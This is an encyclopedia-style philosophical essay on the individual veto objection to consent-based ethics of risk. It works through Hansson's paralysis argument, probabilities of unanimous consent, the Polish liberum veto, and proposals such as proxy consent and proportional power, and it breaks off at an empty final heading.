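# The individual veto problem for consent-based ethics of risk

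## Consent, risk and the power to refuse

The individual veto problem is an objection to consent-based ethics of risk, which holds that nobody may expose another person to a danger without that person's agreement. Critics, notably the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, argue that this rule would let any one person stop any activity that endangers many. The problem arises with chemical plants and car traffic, and more recently with AI systems whose failure might endanger everyone.

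A hypothetical fertiliser factory illustrates the problem. Its emissions give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of death every year, or about 1 in 20,000 over fifty years. The expected toll for the whole neighbourhood is 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century, and in roughly nine decades out of ten the emissions kill nobody. The owners mean no harm, and the fertiliser is useful. The question is whether, before starting production, they need the agreement of only a regulator, most of the neighbours, or all 10,000.

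### Imposing a risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of "risk", and three of them matter for the factory: an unwanted event that may or may not occur (a neighbour's fatal illness), the probability of that event (one in a million), and its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity (0.01 deaths a year). Asking for consent seems more natural when "risk" means one woman's probability of death, because she can accept or refuse it herself, than when it means the expectation value for the whole neighbourhood, which can agree only through some procedure such as a vote.

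A risk imposition is an act or policy by which one party raises the probability of harm to another. The definition does not require fault, so it covers careful drivers as well as drunk ones. A neighbour who smokes raises her own chance of death far more than the factory does, but passive smoking aside, she is not imposing a risk, because the harm would fall on her alone. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, point out that psychologists, social scientists and moral theorists often treat whether a risk is imposed or voluntary as a dimension of the risk itself, alongside its probability and the harm at stake.

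Consent complicates that contrast a little, because people can accept a risk that comes from someone else. If a neighbour signs a form agreeing to the emissions, her case still differs from the smoker's, because the factory still imposes the risk, at the same odds. Her consent changes only whether she has grounds for complaint.

### Consent as the waiver of a claim

The usual explanation for why a signature makes that difference when the emissions stay the same is that permissive consent releases people from duties (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consent*, 2021). Healey (2018) develops this explanation in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*. Suppose a novice hairdresser wants to practise on you. You have a claim-right to control who touches your body, so the hairdresser owes you a duty not to cut your hair. Healey calls this a directed duty because it is owed to a particular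 person, who has a special standing to complain if the hairdresser ignores it. Valid consent cancels the duty and gives the hairdresser a "directed permission", which means only that cutting your hair will not wrong you.

A person's consent releases others only from duties they owe to her. In one of Healey's examples, a woman lets a man eat her salad, but he has promised a third person that he will not eat it. Because she consents, he does not wrong her by eating it, but he still wrongs the third person. Likewise, each of the factory's neighbours can cancel only the duty that the owners owe to her. If 9,999 neighbours consent and one refuses, the owners still owe a duty to the one who refused.

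Healey's account stops short of an individual veto, the power of one affected person to make an activity impermissible by refusing. He argues that consent bears only indirectly on whether an act is permissible all things considered. Two surgeons who consent to sex with each other while they should be operating do not wrong one another, but they seriously wrong their patient, and their consent does not make the act right. By the same reasoning, an act done without consent need not be wrong overall, if other considerations can outweigh the duty that consent would have waived. A defender of the neighbour's veto therefore has to add two premises, that the neighbour has a claim against so small an increase in her risk and that no benefit to other people is enough to override that claim. Most replies to the veto problem reject one or the other.

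The consent at issue here is actual consent, which a person really gives, though not necessarily in writing. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a patient who sees the needle and silently holds out her arm. Many bioethicists count this as tacit consent, which is a form of actual consent. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would give under imagined conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious stranger on the ground that most people would want the treatment. Critics of "presumed consent" hold, in Eyal's account, that silence expresses agreement only where a convention gives it that meaning. No convention makes a neighbour's failure to write to the factory count as agreement. The owners could still appeal to hypothetical consent, arguing that she would agree if she were better informed, or if she had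 to choose rules for factories without knowing which house was hers.

Only actual consent gives people a veto, because a real person can withhold it for good reasons or bad ones. With hypothetical consent, whoever describes the imagined conditions largely determines the answer, and the refusal of a person actually exposed to the risk may not count.

### The patient's veto

Actual consent has the most authority in medicine. During the twentieth century, the doctrine of informed consent displaced an older ethos that the doctor knew best. The doctrine requires that the patient understand what the doctor proposes, agree voluntarily, and have the capacity to decide. If a capable adult withholds consent to a substantial intervention in her body, the doctors may not go ahead, even if they all recommend it and even if she had previously agreed.

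The right to refuse treatment is a remarkable power to give to someone with no medical training. Eyal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how odd it is with Plato's argument against democracy, that sick people consult a physician rather than take a vote. Democrats can reply that many voters may judge better together than any one expert. In medicine, that reply would favour the doctors, because there are several of them and only one patient. Yet when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, her decision is final, even though the transfusion might save her life.

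Ethicists disagree about why doctors must respect a patient's refusal. Protecting the patient cannot be the reason in the transfusion case. Respect for autonomous choice is a better explanation, but it doesn't cover a patient who refuses surgery because of a simple misunderstanding. His choice is hardly autonomous, yet doctors still may not strap him down. Other explanations start from the body. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin observed that a client whose architect ignores her can move out of the house, but nobody can move out of her body. His remark also applies outside the hospital, to any danger that people cannot escape.

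Whatever explains the patient's veto, three facts about treatment make it workable. First, the doctor knows whose consent to ask for. Second, the hospital can withhold blood from one patient and still give it to another, so her refusal decides nothing for him. Third, other people can tolerate the result of a refusal, which may be a disaster for her but leaves everyone else's treatment unchanged. The rule as Eyal states it includes a limit on this third point, since it applies only where third parties are not in severe jeopardy.

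The last of these facts holds less clearly in medical research. If nobody volunteers for a risky trial, a drug that would have helped many people may never reach them. But when one person refuses, the investigators lose only one volunteer and can ask somebody else.

### What the factory lacks

Identifying the people to ask is a real difficulty for the factory's owners, but the smallest one. The figure of 10,000 is accurate only for a single day, because families move in, children are born, and a shift in the prevailing wind exposes another village. Parents would have to decide for infants. With enough clerks, the owners could keep a register and seek consent for everyone on it.

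The owners cannot run the plant for the households that agreed and switch it off for the one that did not, because its emissions reach them all. No amount of clerical work would change that. If the owners could pipe clean air to any house on request, asking all 10,000 households would only be tedious, since they could handle each refusal by installing one pipe. Without the pipes, one household's refusal determines the outcome for all the others.

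That is also why the result of a refusal is harder to tolerate. A patient who declines a transfusion bears most of the harm herself, whereas a neighbour who refuses the emissions avoids a very small danger and leaves the losses to the workers, the farmers who wanted the fertiliser, and those among the other 9,999 who were willing to live with the plant.

Even medical ethics does not extend the veto to cases like this. Changes to traffic rules can greatly alter accident rates and affect health more than most clinical treatment does. Yet hardly anyone thinks they require each citizen's agreement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent notes. Clinical consent is therefore a weak precedent for a neighbour's veto. She may still have one, because common practice could be wrong, and Eyal leaves open whether the clinical and public-health standards can both be right.

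Some writers have nonetheless tried to apply informed consent to engineering, where scale is not the only obstacle. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, sets scale aside because others had discussed it at length, and still finds reasons why a patient's judgment binds her doctors while the public's judgment about a technology is only advisory. The main reason concerns knowledge. In medicine, experts estimate the risk under fairly controlled conditions, and the patient then decides whether it is worth taking, a question of values on which she is the authority. With technologies, the two stages overlap. The factory's one-in-a-million figure would come from a model based on assumptions about wind, filters and the diligence of the maintenance crew. A neighbour may therefore refuse because she finds the risk unacceptable or because she doesn't believe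 the estimate.

Asveld concludes that technological decisions call for more extensive debate than medical ones but "less decisive authority for the individual". The argument seems sound but incomplete, because doubt about the risk estimate can also be a reason to give the individual more authority. If someone else chose the assumptions behind the estimate, the person who will breathe the emissions has more reason to want a say that affects the decision. Asveld also takes medical and technological decision-making as they currently stand, and allows that respect for autonomy might require them to change.

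Patients have also usually accepted the point of medicine before anyone asks for their consent, since otherwise they would not have come, whereas neighbours of a chemical plant have not accepted its purpose in this way. Asveld cites Dutch campaigners against 3G phone masts who objected that the masts served only luxury, and a neighbour might similarly doubt that the country needs more fertiliser. Medical benefits typically go to a particular sick person, while insurance spreads the costs over society. A chemical plant tends to benefit society at large but concentrate the danger on the people who live nearby.

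### The trouble with adding up

That concentration draws ethicists of risk to consent despite the difficulties, because the standard alternative ignores it. Conventional risk-benefit analysis multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and sums the results over everyone affected. Suppose an analyst prices a death at $10 million. The factory's expected toll of 0.01 deaths then costs $100,000 a year. The factory passes if its benefits, net of its other costs, exceed that amount, even if they all go to shareholders on another continent.

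The method's verdict also does not depend on how the danger is spread. If the chimney directed all its emissions at a single house, one woman would face a 1 in 100 chance of death each year and the other 9,999 neighbours would face none. Over fifty years the plant would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of killing her, but the expected toll would still be 0.01 deaths a year. In some cases the method favours concentrating the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk gives the choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the method requires exposing the one person.

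According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, the trouble arises because the calculation is impersonal. It treats people only as bearers of gains and losses, so a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another, and endangering yourself for a profit is treated the same as endangering someone else for the same profit. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, calls this kind of reasoning aggregative and says that the wish to put principled limits on it is one of the chief motives for contractualism, the family of moral theories based on what each person could agree to.

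Summing does have advantages. It gives an answer whenever the analyst has numbers, it guards against harmful over-caution, and it counts the farmers who need the fertiliser, whose interests also matter. A utilitarian can also replace the simple expected-value rule with one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but the decision still rests with the person doing the weighing.

*Risk Ethics* describes the underlying conflict as one between two principles, using Hansson's terms. On the collectivist principle, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if a greater benefit, to her or to others, outweighs it. On the individualist principle, the benefit has to be hers. The individualist principle would rule out the chimney aimed at one house unless the woman who lives there gained enough to make up for the risk. But it would not require her consent, because an official with good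 data could work out her gains and losses without asking her. A rule of actual consent would leave the decision to her. A neighbour with a well-paid job at the plant might refuse despite a net gain on the official's figures, while a retired neighbour who gains nothing might agree out of goodwill. Under that rule, the owners could mention the farmers' harvest when asking the woman to agree, but it could not replace her consent. They would have to ask all 10,000 for their consent.

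## The objection that anyone could stop anything

The same rule would apply to nearly everything else that people do near one another. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) uses driving and coal fires as examples. Every car in a town slightly increases the chance that somebody there dies in an accident, so if actual consent is required, each resident has a veto over everyone else's driving. A coal fire adds to the health risks of the people who breathe its smoke, so a man who wants to heat his house with coal needs all of them to agree. The residents can then all block one another, which Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

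He needs only a few sentences for this. With the unstated steps filled in, the paralysis argument runs as follows:

1. Exposing other people to a risk is permissible only if every one of them actually consents.
2. In a complex society, almost everyone does things that slightly raise the risks to many other people.
3. So any one of those people can make almost any such activity impermissible by refusing.
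4. Among so many people, somebody will refuse.
5. So almost all of these activities are impermissible.
6. A moral rule that forbids almost all ordinary activity is unacceptable.
7. So the rule in step 1 is unacceptable.

The conclusion is compatible with much of what draws people to consent. Hansson holds that each of us has a prima facie right that others not endanger us, meaning a right that stands unless something overrides it. On his proposal, fair terms of exchange among people who endanger one another can override it, as can the right-holder's agreement.

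The objection also applies to principles that do not require consent. The individualist principle, which demands a net benefit for the person exposed, could stop all car traffic as well. Hansson points out that a resident of Stockholm gets nothing from strangers' driving, but it adds to her risk of an accident or of a disease caused by air pollution. *Risk Ethics* objects more generally that the individualist principle lets minorities prevent social progress. Any theory that protects each person separately, and does not let other people's gains count against that protection, will face some version of this difficulty. Requiring consent makes it worse, because even a resident who gains from other people's driving can refuse.

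The worry is older than Hansson's paper. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates a person's rights. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that an unqualified right against risk would require drastic restrictions on freedom of action. He cites Samuel Scheffler's 1985 essay on the role of consent in legitimating risky activity and Christopher Schroeder's 1986 article "Rights Against Risks" for this point. Scheffler's essay appeared in *To Breathe Freely*, a collection on risk, consent and air, which also includes an essay by Judith Jarvis Thomson on imposing risks.

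Thomson's essay helps to explain why anyone would want such a right. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, cites it for the idea of a "pure" risk imposition, one that harms nobody. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. He has suffered no injury or fear, yet it seems plain that the gunman violated his rights, and the obvious candidate is a right against the risk itself. But if there is such a right, Smith goes on, a neighbour who makes toast seems to violate it too. Using a toaster carries some chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the person next door, who presumably has no right against his neighbour's making toast.

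### Somebody will refuse

Hansson does not argue for the fourth step. He assumes that in a society where people could block one another, they would, but people often don't use a power they have.

Requiring actual consent could prevent people from driving even if nobody refused, because the consent has to be obtained. A driver who spent one minute on each of 10,000 residents would need almost seven days without sleep before she could set off. If all 10,000 wanted to drive, they would have to exchange about 100 million permissions. Some residents would be travelling or unconscious in hospital. Silence counts as consent only where a convention makes it so, so a resident who could not answer would stop the driver just as a refusal would. The town could save time by asking each resident once for a standing permission that covered all drivers, but it would still need 10,000 signatures, and nobody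 could drive if one were missing.

Unanimous consent is hard to get from a large group, even when each member is almost certain to agree. Suppose each of the fertiliser factory's 10,000 neighbours agrees with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that they all agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.000045, so the owners would get unanimous consent about once in 22,000 cases.

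When refusals are rare, there is a convenient approximation. If *k* is the number of refusals the owners should expect on average, the chance of unanimity is about *e*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *e* is roughly 2.718. With 10,000 neighbours and a refusal rate of 1 in 1,000, *k* is 10. A group ten times smaller with a refusal rate ten times higher would give the owners practically the same chance. These are the chances that everyone agrees for some other combinations:

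| People asked | 1 in 1,000 refuses | 1 in 10,000 refuses | 1 in 100,000 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 37% | 90% |

For an even chance of unanimous consent, the owners would need a neighbourhood where only about one person in 14,400 was inclined to refuse. In a city of a million people with the original refusal rate, the probability of unanimity is less than 1 in 10^400.

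These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the answers are independent. Suppose the neighbours' answers depend on whether a newspaper discovers that the owners falsified a safety report. If it does, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening, each neighbour refuses with probability 0.1. Otherwise everybody agrees. The average refusal rate is still 1 in 1,000, but now all 10,000 agree in 99 cases out of 100. When people refuse for the same reason, their refusals are concentrated in a few proposals, and most proposals receive none.

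Differences between people, by contrast, make unanimity less likely. If ten neighbours would never agree to a chemical plant and the other 9,990 always would, the average willingness is again 0.999, but the chance of unanimity is zero. This case seems closer to most real neighbourhoods than the newspaper story, since a town of 10,000 is likely to include a few people who distrust the company, or industry in general, whatever the evidence.

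The calculation also treats the proposal as fixed. Owners who met with refusals would offer better filters or look for another site, and some neighbours would change their minds. Others might refuse because of the offers, since a neighbour who knows that only her signature is missing can ask a high price for it. The figure of one in 22,000 is therefore not a reliable forecast of how a town would respond. But it makes the fourth step plausible, because when a large group of people decide independently, even a tiny rate of refusal makes a proposal that needs unanimous consent almost certain to fail.

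### A parliament that needed everyone

The best-known historical test of such a requirement is the *liberum veto* of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Any deputy to the Sejm, its parliament, could end a session by objecting, which also voided everything the session had already agreed. The practice is usually dated to 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit. By the usual count, the Commonwealth held about 150 parliaments between 1573 and 1763, and around a third of them passed no legislation, mostly because of the veto. During the three-decade reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one parliament completed its business. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had already annexed part of the country, and they divided up the rest by the end of 1795.

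Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the rule. The traditional view is that the veto left the state unable to raise the money and soldiers it needed against its neighbours. Others regard the veto more as a symptom. Great landowners and foreign courts paid deputies to break up sessions, and they might have found other means without it. The timing gives this second view some support, because the Sejm had sought unanimity long before 1652 and sessions failed much less often then. The refusals of the eighteenth century had common causes, which the independence assumption leaves out.

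The Polish case offers mixed support for Hansson's argument. The deputies numbered at most a few hundred and could block only laws, whereas the consent rule would give thousands of people a veto over private acts such as driving. If the smaller power did so much damage, the larger one looks unworkable. But a deputy could wreck a session over matters that posed no danger to him, and could sell his objection to a foreign envoy. The factory's neighbour could veto only risks to herself, although a rule of actual consent would not stop her from using that veto for some other purpose.

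Vetoes also cause deadlock when only a few groups hold them. *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring* (Levy and O’Flynn, 2024) reports that constitutions that let particular ethnic or national groups block decisions, as in Northern Ireland and Bosnia, have often led to severe deadlock. But a formal power to object does not always have this effect. Some bodies decide by consensus, adopting a proposal without a vote if nobody openly dissents, and their members are much less free to block a decision than the rule suggests. These members usually have to go on dealing with one another. That might restrain people in a village, but the thousands of strangers who breathe a city's air have less reason to care what the others think of them.

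### When doing nothing is also dangerous

According to Levy and O'Flynn, deadlock in Northern Ireland or Bosnia also raises the risk of renewed communal violence, so a group that blocks a decision there may put other people in danger. This suggests a different version of the paralysis argument, which does not depend on how stubborn people are.

In the practical version of the objection, a refusal always leaves something permissible. The owners can leave the factory unbuilt, and the driver can stay at home. They may lose by doing so, but they can still follow the rule. Hansson also mentions decisions in which every option carries a risk and every party claims a right to avoid it. If each option has someone who refuses it, a rule of actual consent forbids them all, and the decision-maker will act wrongly whatever she does.

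One of Hansson's cases illustrates this, although he uses it to criticise the summing of expected harms. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. If the factory sends in the only competent repairman, he will have a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. If it instead releases the gas into the air, he will be in no particular danger, but each of 10,000 people nearby will have a 0.001 probability of dying from the gas. Under a rule of actual consent, the repairman could block the repair, and any one of the 10,000 could block the release. Leaving the leak alone would presumably endanger someone too.

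How common such cases are depends on what counts as imposing a risk. If it means raising the probability of harm to another person, inaction usually imposes no risk. For example, owners who decide against building a fertiliser factory leave farmers' risk of a poor harvest unchanged. A defender of consent can therefore say that the rule nearly always permits at least one option, which is leaving other people alone. A critic who denies this has to count failing to protect people as endangering them, and many who are drawn to consent-based ethics reject that.

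The reply does not cover dangers that somebody has already created. The company put the gas in the machine room, so it can hardly claim to be leaving its neighbours alone if it now does nothing. A country with nuclear waste in temporary storage is in a similar position. It can keep the waste where it is, move it by rail or bury it near some village, and each choice exposes different people. Their descendants, who cannot be asked, will bear part of the risk. A universal veto gives no guidance in such cases, even if everyone is reasonable.

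A harder problem is that enforcing a veto can itself put other people at risk. Suppose one neighbour refuses consent and the state closes a fertiliser factory that is already running. Fertiliser becomes scarce, and some farmers face a higher risk of ruin than before. Taken literally, the rule should give those farmers a veto over the closure too. The consent theorist will answer that the closure takes nothing the farmers were entitled to, because they never had a claim to fertiliser whose production wronged the neighbours. That may well be right, but it relies on a prior view of who is entitled to what, which the rule of consent cannot supply by itself.

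The practical version applies to far more activities, but a determined critic of modern technology could accept that most driving and coal burning should stop and deny that this is absurd. Giving up modern technology would not satisfy the rule either, though. People without cars and power stations would still light wood fires, keep animals that sometimes kick strangers, and pass infections to one another. Steigleder adds that everybody has, within limits, a right to act in ways that impose risks on others, because a ban on all such action would take away too much of people's freedom. Refusing consent therefore restricts what other people may do with their own lives, as well as inconveniencing them, and a theory that starts from respect for individuals has to give that restriction some weight.

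### Asking the public as a doctor asks a patient

Writers have tried to apply informed consent to land-use planning and business as well as engineering. Asveld had doubts about what the public can know about a technology. Critics who look at scale raise other objections, including that it is impossible to give everyone a veto over an engineering project.

They also object that nobody can identify the affected group precisely enough to know whose consent to seek. A register of households deals with people who move in and out, but somebody still has to decide how far from the chimney it should extend, and observation may not settle that. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a substance that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, which means five extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance. He writes that, as a rule of thumb, studies of human populations reliably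 detect an increase only if it is at least about a tenth of the existing rate. For a disease that kills one person in ten, a pollutant could therefore add as much as 1 in 100 to everyone's lifetime risk without any study revealing it.

The fertiliser factory adds only about 1 in 20,000 to a neighbour's risk of death over fifty years. Its owners could not detect the extra deaths anywhere, so they would have to use a model of how the emissions spread to set the edge of the affected area. Someone who lived just outside it could object that the model was wrong, but she would have no veto to back her objection. This seems a serious difficulty, though it affects other approaches too, since a regulator who wanted to compensate the neighbours, or let them vote, would also have to decide who they were.

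These critics' main complaint is that people are asked only to accept or reject a finished plan. A patient usually chooses whether to accept a treatment that somebody else has proposed. If a company treats the public in the same way, it designs the plant, picks the site and then asks the neighbours for their consent. The neighbours have no part in developing alternatives, such as a smaller plant, a different process or no plant at all. On this view, a consent requirement is too lenient on the company as well as too strict, because people can have a veto over the final plan but no say in the decisions that led to it.

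A veto is nonetheless a good way to get a say. Owners who know that a neighbour can stop the plant have good reason to find out early what she would accept. The problem returns when thousands of neighbours hold the same power and want different things. A higher chimney might satisfy the nearest street but carry the emissions to a village that had none before, whose residents could then veto the plan themselves. A veto lets each person reject a plan but not put a better one in place. These objections are much weaker when a company deals with people one at a time, as it does with a customer or an employee, because it knows whom to ask and can change the terms for one person without changing them for everybody.

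### What a refusal could still decide

One reply to the paralysis argument is that an act can infringe somebody's right and still be permissible. Smith attributes this reply to the philosopher David McCarthy, who accepts that every risk imposition, however slight, infringes a right. McCarthy gives the example of a person who suddenly falls ill and will die without a drug that belongs to someone else, with no time to ask for it. Taking the drug infringes the owner's right, but it seems permissible because the person's life is at stake. Imposing everyday risks could be permissible in the same way, whenever the reasons for an activity sufficiently outweigh the burden on the people exposed.

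Smith thinks McCarthy's reply makes rights too easy to override. Saving a life is a strong reason to override a right, but wanting a slice of toast is not, and if wanting toast is enough, the right gives the neighbour very little protection. The reply also keeps the right against risk only by giving up the individual veto. If good enough reasons can override a refusal, the person who refuses may still have a complaint, but she can no longer stop the activity.

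Hansson insists that a right against risk does not disappear when it is overridden, so the people exposed may still be owed something. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers what they might be owed when an activity that greatly benefits society causes a severe but foreseeable harm. Like Hansson, he uses ordinary examples, such as a driver whose brakes fail on the way to work or an electrical appliance that short-circuits and starts a fire.

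A defender of consent who wants refusals to remain decisive has to narrow the rule instead. The paralysis argument works against a requirement that covers every risk, however small, and every person exposed to it, but it is much weaker against one that covers only large risks to a few people. In the earlier variation on the factory, where the chimney directs all its emissions at a single house and gives the woman inside a 1 in 100 chance of death each year, the owners need only her consent. If she refuses, they have to redirect the chimney or do without it, and everyone else can still drive to work. A limit on the size of the risk would exempt the toaster and might exempt the original factory, though critics will ask what the limit is based on.

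The argument also concerns the combined effect of many vetoes. A society could require everyone's agreement to one rare and unusually dangerous kind of project and still function, so long as it did not require the same for driving, heating and most of its factories. But it would probably never carry out such a project. With thousands or millions of people to ask, requiring unanimous consent comes close to banning the project, so anyone who defends the requirement needs reasons good enough to justify a ban.

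## Those who keep actual consent

Some philosophers accept that requiring actual consent from everyone put at risk would stop many projects, but they keep the requirement. On their view, a company has to ask 10,000 people only because it proposes to endanger 10,000 people, so it has little ground to complain about how many it must ask.

### A claim that does not shrink in a crowd

Suppose the fertiliser factory's emissions reached only one house and gave the woman there the usual one-in-a-million chance of death each year. If the owners need her consent then, it is hard to see why they should stop needing it when the wind also carries the emissions to 9,999 other houses. Her danger is the same, and nobody has offered her anything in return. If exposing more people weakened her claim, the owners could get round her refusal by exposing the rest of the town.

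Her refusal mostly burdens the farmers, who need the fertiliser just as much when the emissions reach only one house. A critic might say that her refusal now burdens others more, but if the farmers' need can override it when she is in a crowd, it should be able to override it when she is alone. A stronger objection is that one woman may well agree, but among 10,000 people somebody almost certainly won't, so a rule of consent blocks far more when it covers crowds. That is a good reason to worry about the rule, but it doesn't weaken her own claim.

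Defenders can add that people keep a right even when respecting it is inconvenient. Medical research offers a precedent in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on human beings. *Climate Change and Professional Responsibility*, which proposes a similar declaration for engineers, presents the Helsinki code as an answer to the idea that the ends justify the means. Investigators could probably test drugs faster if they enrolled patients without asking, and some people would live longer as a result, but few would conclude that patients have no right to refuse.

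The precedent is less helpful with driving and heating, where one refusal stops the activity for everyone. Steigleder objects to the loss of freedom this would bring and wants to qualify the right against risk, but he also holds that a rights-based ethics cannot treat endangering others as insignificant.

Another argument for consent is about who has the power to decide. *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (Nyholm 2020) describes how people in Arizona threw rocks at experimental self-driving cars, slashed their tyres and waved guns at them. One of Uber's test cars had hit and killed a local resident. A man named O'Polka told the *New York Times* that he didn't want to be the companies' "real-world mistake".

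*Dominating Risk Impositions* uses O'Polka's case to argue that imposing a risk can be a form of domination. The law did not require anyone to consult the residents before the tests, and the state based its decision largely on its own interests and the companies'. People who impose risks this way act as though they had a right to decide which safe options others should have. Better brakes would not fully answer that complaint, because O'Polka would still have no part in the decision.

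A veto would give O'Polka a say, but so might a public hearing or a vote, since part of the complaint is that nobody represented him. If he could stop the tests alone, he would be deciding for residents who wanted the cars, so the argument from domination also applies to the veto. Domination is therefore a strong reason to give people some control over the risks they face, but a weaker reason to give each of them complete control.

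### Consent by proxy

The best-known proposal to bring informed consent into engineering comes from *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook that Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger first published in 1983. They regard engineering as a kind of social experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) bases his own account on the similar idea that engineers can't learn everything about a new technology in the laboratory, so society learns the rest by using it. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a bridge of a familiar design. If the public are the subjects of an experiment, it seems natural to ask for their consent, as a medical investigator would.

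Martin and Schinzinger realised that engineers often can't identify everyone affected. For such cases they set two conditions. The information a rational person would need must circulate widely in an understandable form, and a group must consent as a proxy for the many people who share its interests, concerns and exposure to the risk.

van de Poel asks whether the proxy group must be unanimous. If it must, he thinks the requirement may still be too strict, and if a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent.

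Unanimity is much easier to reach in a small group. If each member agrees with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a panel of twenty will be unanimous 98 per cent of the time, whereas all 10,000 neighbours would agree about once in 22,000 cases. But the panel reaches unanimity more often because it leaves most people out. If ten of the 10,000 neighbours would never accept a chemical plant, a randomly chosen panel of twenty would include at least one of them only about 2 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the panel could agree unanimously on behalf of ten people who would have refused.

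Whether this counts as actual consent depends on where the proxies get their authority. If every neighbour had appointed a proxy and could dismiss her, the proxy's agreement would be the neighbour's own consent, given indirectly. But the owners would then need 10,000 appointments, which are no easier to get than 10,000 signatures. If an official picks the panel because its members resemble everyone else, the neighbours who aren't on it have not agreed to anything. Martin and Schinzinger presumably have something like this second arrangement in mind, since people nobody can identify can't appoint a proxy. Their proposal takes the power to refuse away from everyone except the panel.

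Van de Poel observes that the condition about information sometimes can't be met for a new technology, because the information a rational person would need doesn't exist yet. He would still inform the public, but *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* replaces individual consent with the approval of a democratically legitimised body. It also requires that people have a say in how the experiment is set up and be able to withdraw from it. The right to withdraw gives each person a power of her own, but a neighbour of the factory would have to move house to use it.

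### Waste under a mountain and particles in sunscreen

Kristin Shrader-Frechette, an American philosopher of science, has called for consent in one of the hardest cases, the storage of nuclear waste. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993) she opposed permanent burial at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, partly because many Nevadans rejected the site and their descendants could not be asked. She preferred storage that people could monitor and reverse.

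Reversible storage doesn't obtain the descendants' consent, but it lets them reject the arrangement later, which a sealed repository makes much harder. Meanwhile, much of America's spent fuel sits at power stations whose neighbours never consented either, so a Nevadan who refused a repository would protect herself but prolong the risk to them.

Nevada's case also shows that a formal right of refusal can give a state no power to stop a project. Federal law allowed Nevada to object to the site, but an objection only made Congress vote again. The governor objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him within a few months by simple majorities.

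Shrader-Frechette later made a similar demand about nanomaterials, substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) quote her view that governments must help citizens attain their "rights to free informed consent to nano-related risks", but they agree with Hansson (2006) that informed consent doesn't suit collective exposure. They apply it only to people who handle nanomaterials at work or buy products containing them.

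Within those limits, people can have real power to refuse. A shopper who distrusts a sunscreen can leave it on the shelf without stopping others from buying it. A worker is in a weaker position because she may depend on her employer for both her wages and her knowledge of the danger. Spruit and colleagues argue that consent is valid only if people have room to reflect on what influences them, and that reflection "cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives". If refusing means losing her job, the worker's signature may show only that she needs the money. This version preserves the meaning of consent by applying it to fewer risks, and it does not cover a swimmer who never bought the sunscreen but bathes in a lake where others have washed it off.

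### How much say for how much at stake

Asveld (2008), in *Respect for Autonomy and Technological Risks*, starts from a principle that seems to give everyone a veto. If I find a technology unacceptable because of its risks, respect for my autonomy implies that I shouldn't have to tolerate it in my environment. Her example is the sports utility vehicle (SUV). Owners value the freedom and sense of safety it gives them, but pedestrians have reason to object because, according to research she cites, an accident with an SUV is about twice as likely to kill them.

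In the example, the owner consents to the risks and the pedestrian does not, so following either of them alone would disregard the other's autonomy. Asveld therefore goes beyond the principle and concludes that societies need better collective procedures that take account of the different outlooks of the people involved. She thinks the existing procedures fall short, partly because officials leave it to experts to identify and estimate risks, which excludes residents who may know how a technology behaves locally.

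In her earlier comparison of medicine and technology, Asveld suggests that consultation has to cover a technology's purpose as well as its dangers. Several European countries have experimented with participatory technology assessments, in which organisers inform lay people about a technology, much as a doctor informs a patient, and then ask for their opinion. But the participants' conclusions are advisory, so they have a right to be heard, but the project may go ahead even if they object.

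Collective informed consent could still give people more than an advisory role. It could keep a veto for some decisions and, where a veto seems out of place, give each person power in proportion to her interest in the outcome. The appeal of proportional power is clear when the person refusing has very little at stake. It would be odd if a landowner could deny a field she never uses to people who would otherwise starve. By the same reasoning, somebody who barely smells the factory should have less influence than somebody who lives beneath the chimney.

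With 10,000 equally exposed neighbours, proportional power would give no single neighbour a veto. The woman whose house receives all the emissions is a harder case. If a death is valued at $10 million, her 1 in 100 annual risk of dying gives her a stake of $100,000 a year. If 2,000 farmers each gain $100 a year from the fertiliser, their stakes add up to $200,000, and they can outvote her. She would win if the procedure compared her stake with each farmer's separately, since hers is a thousand times larger. Proportional power therefore protects her only if it comes with a rule against adding up small gains, and that rule would provide most of the protection that the veto was supposed to provide.

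### Consent or full liability

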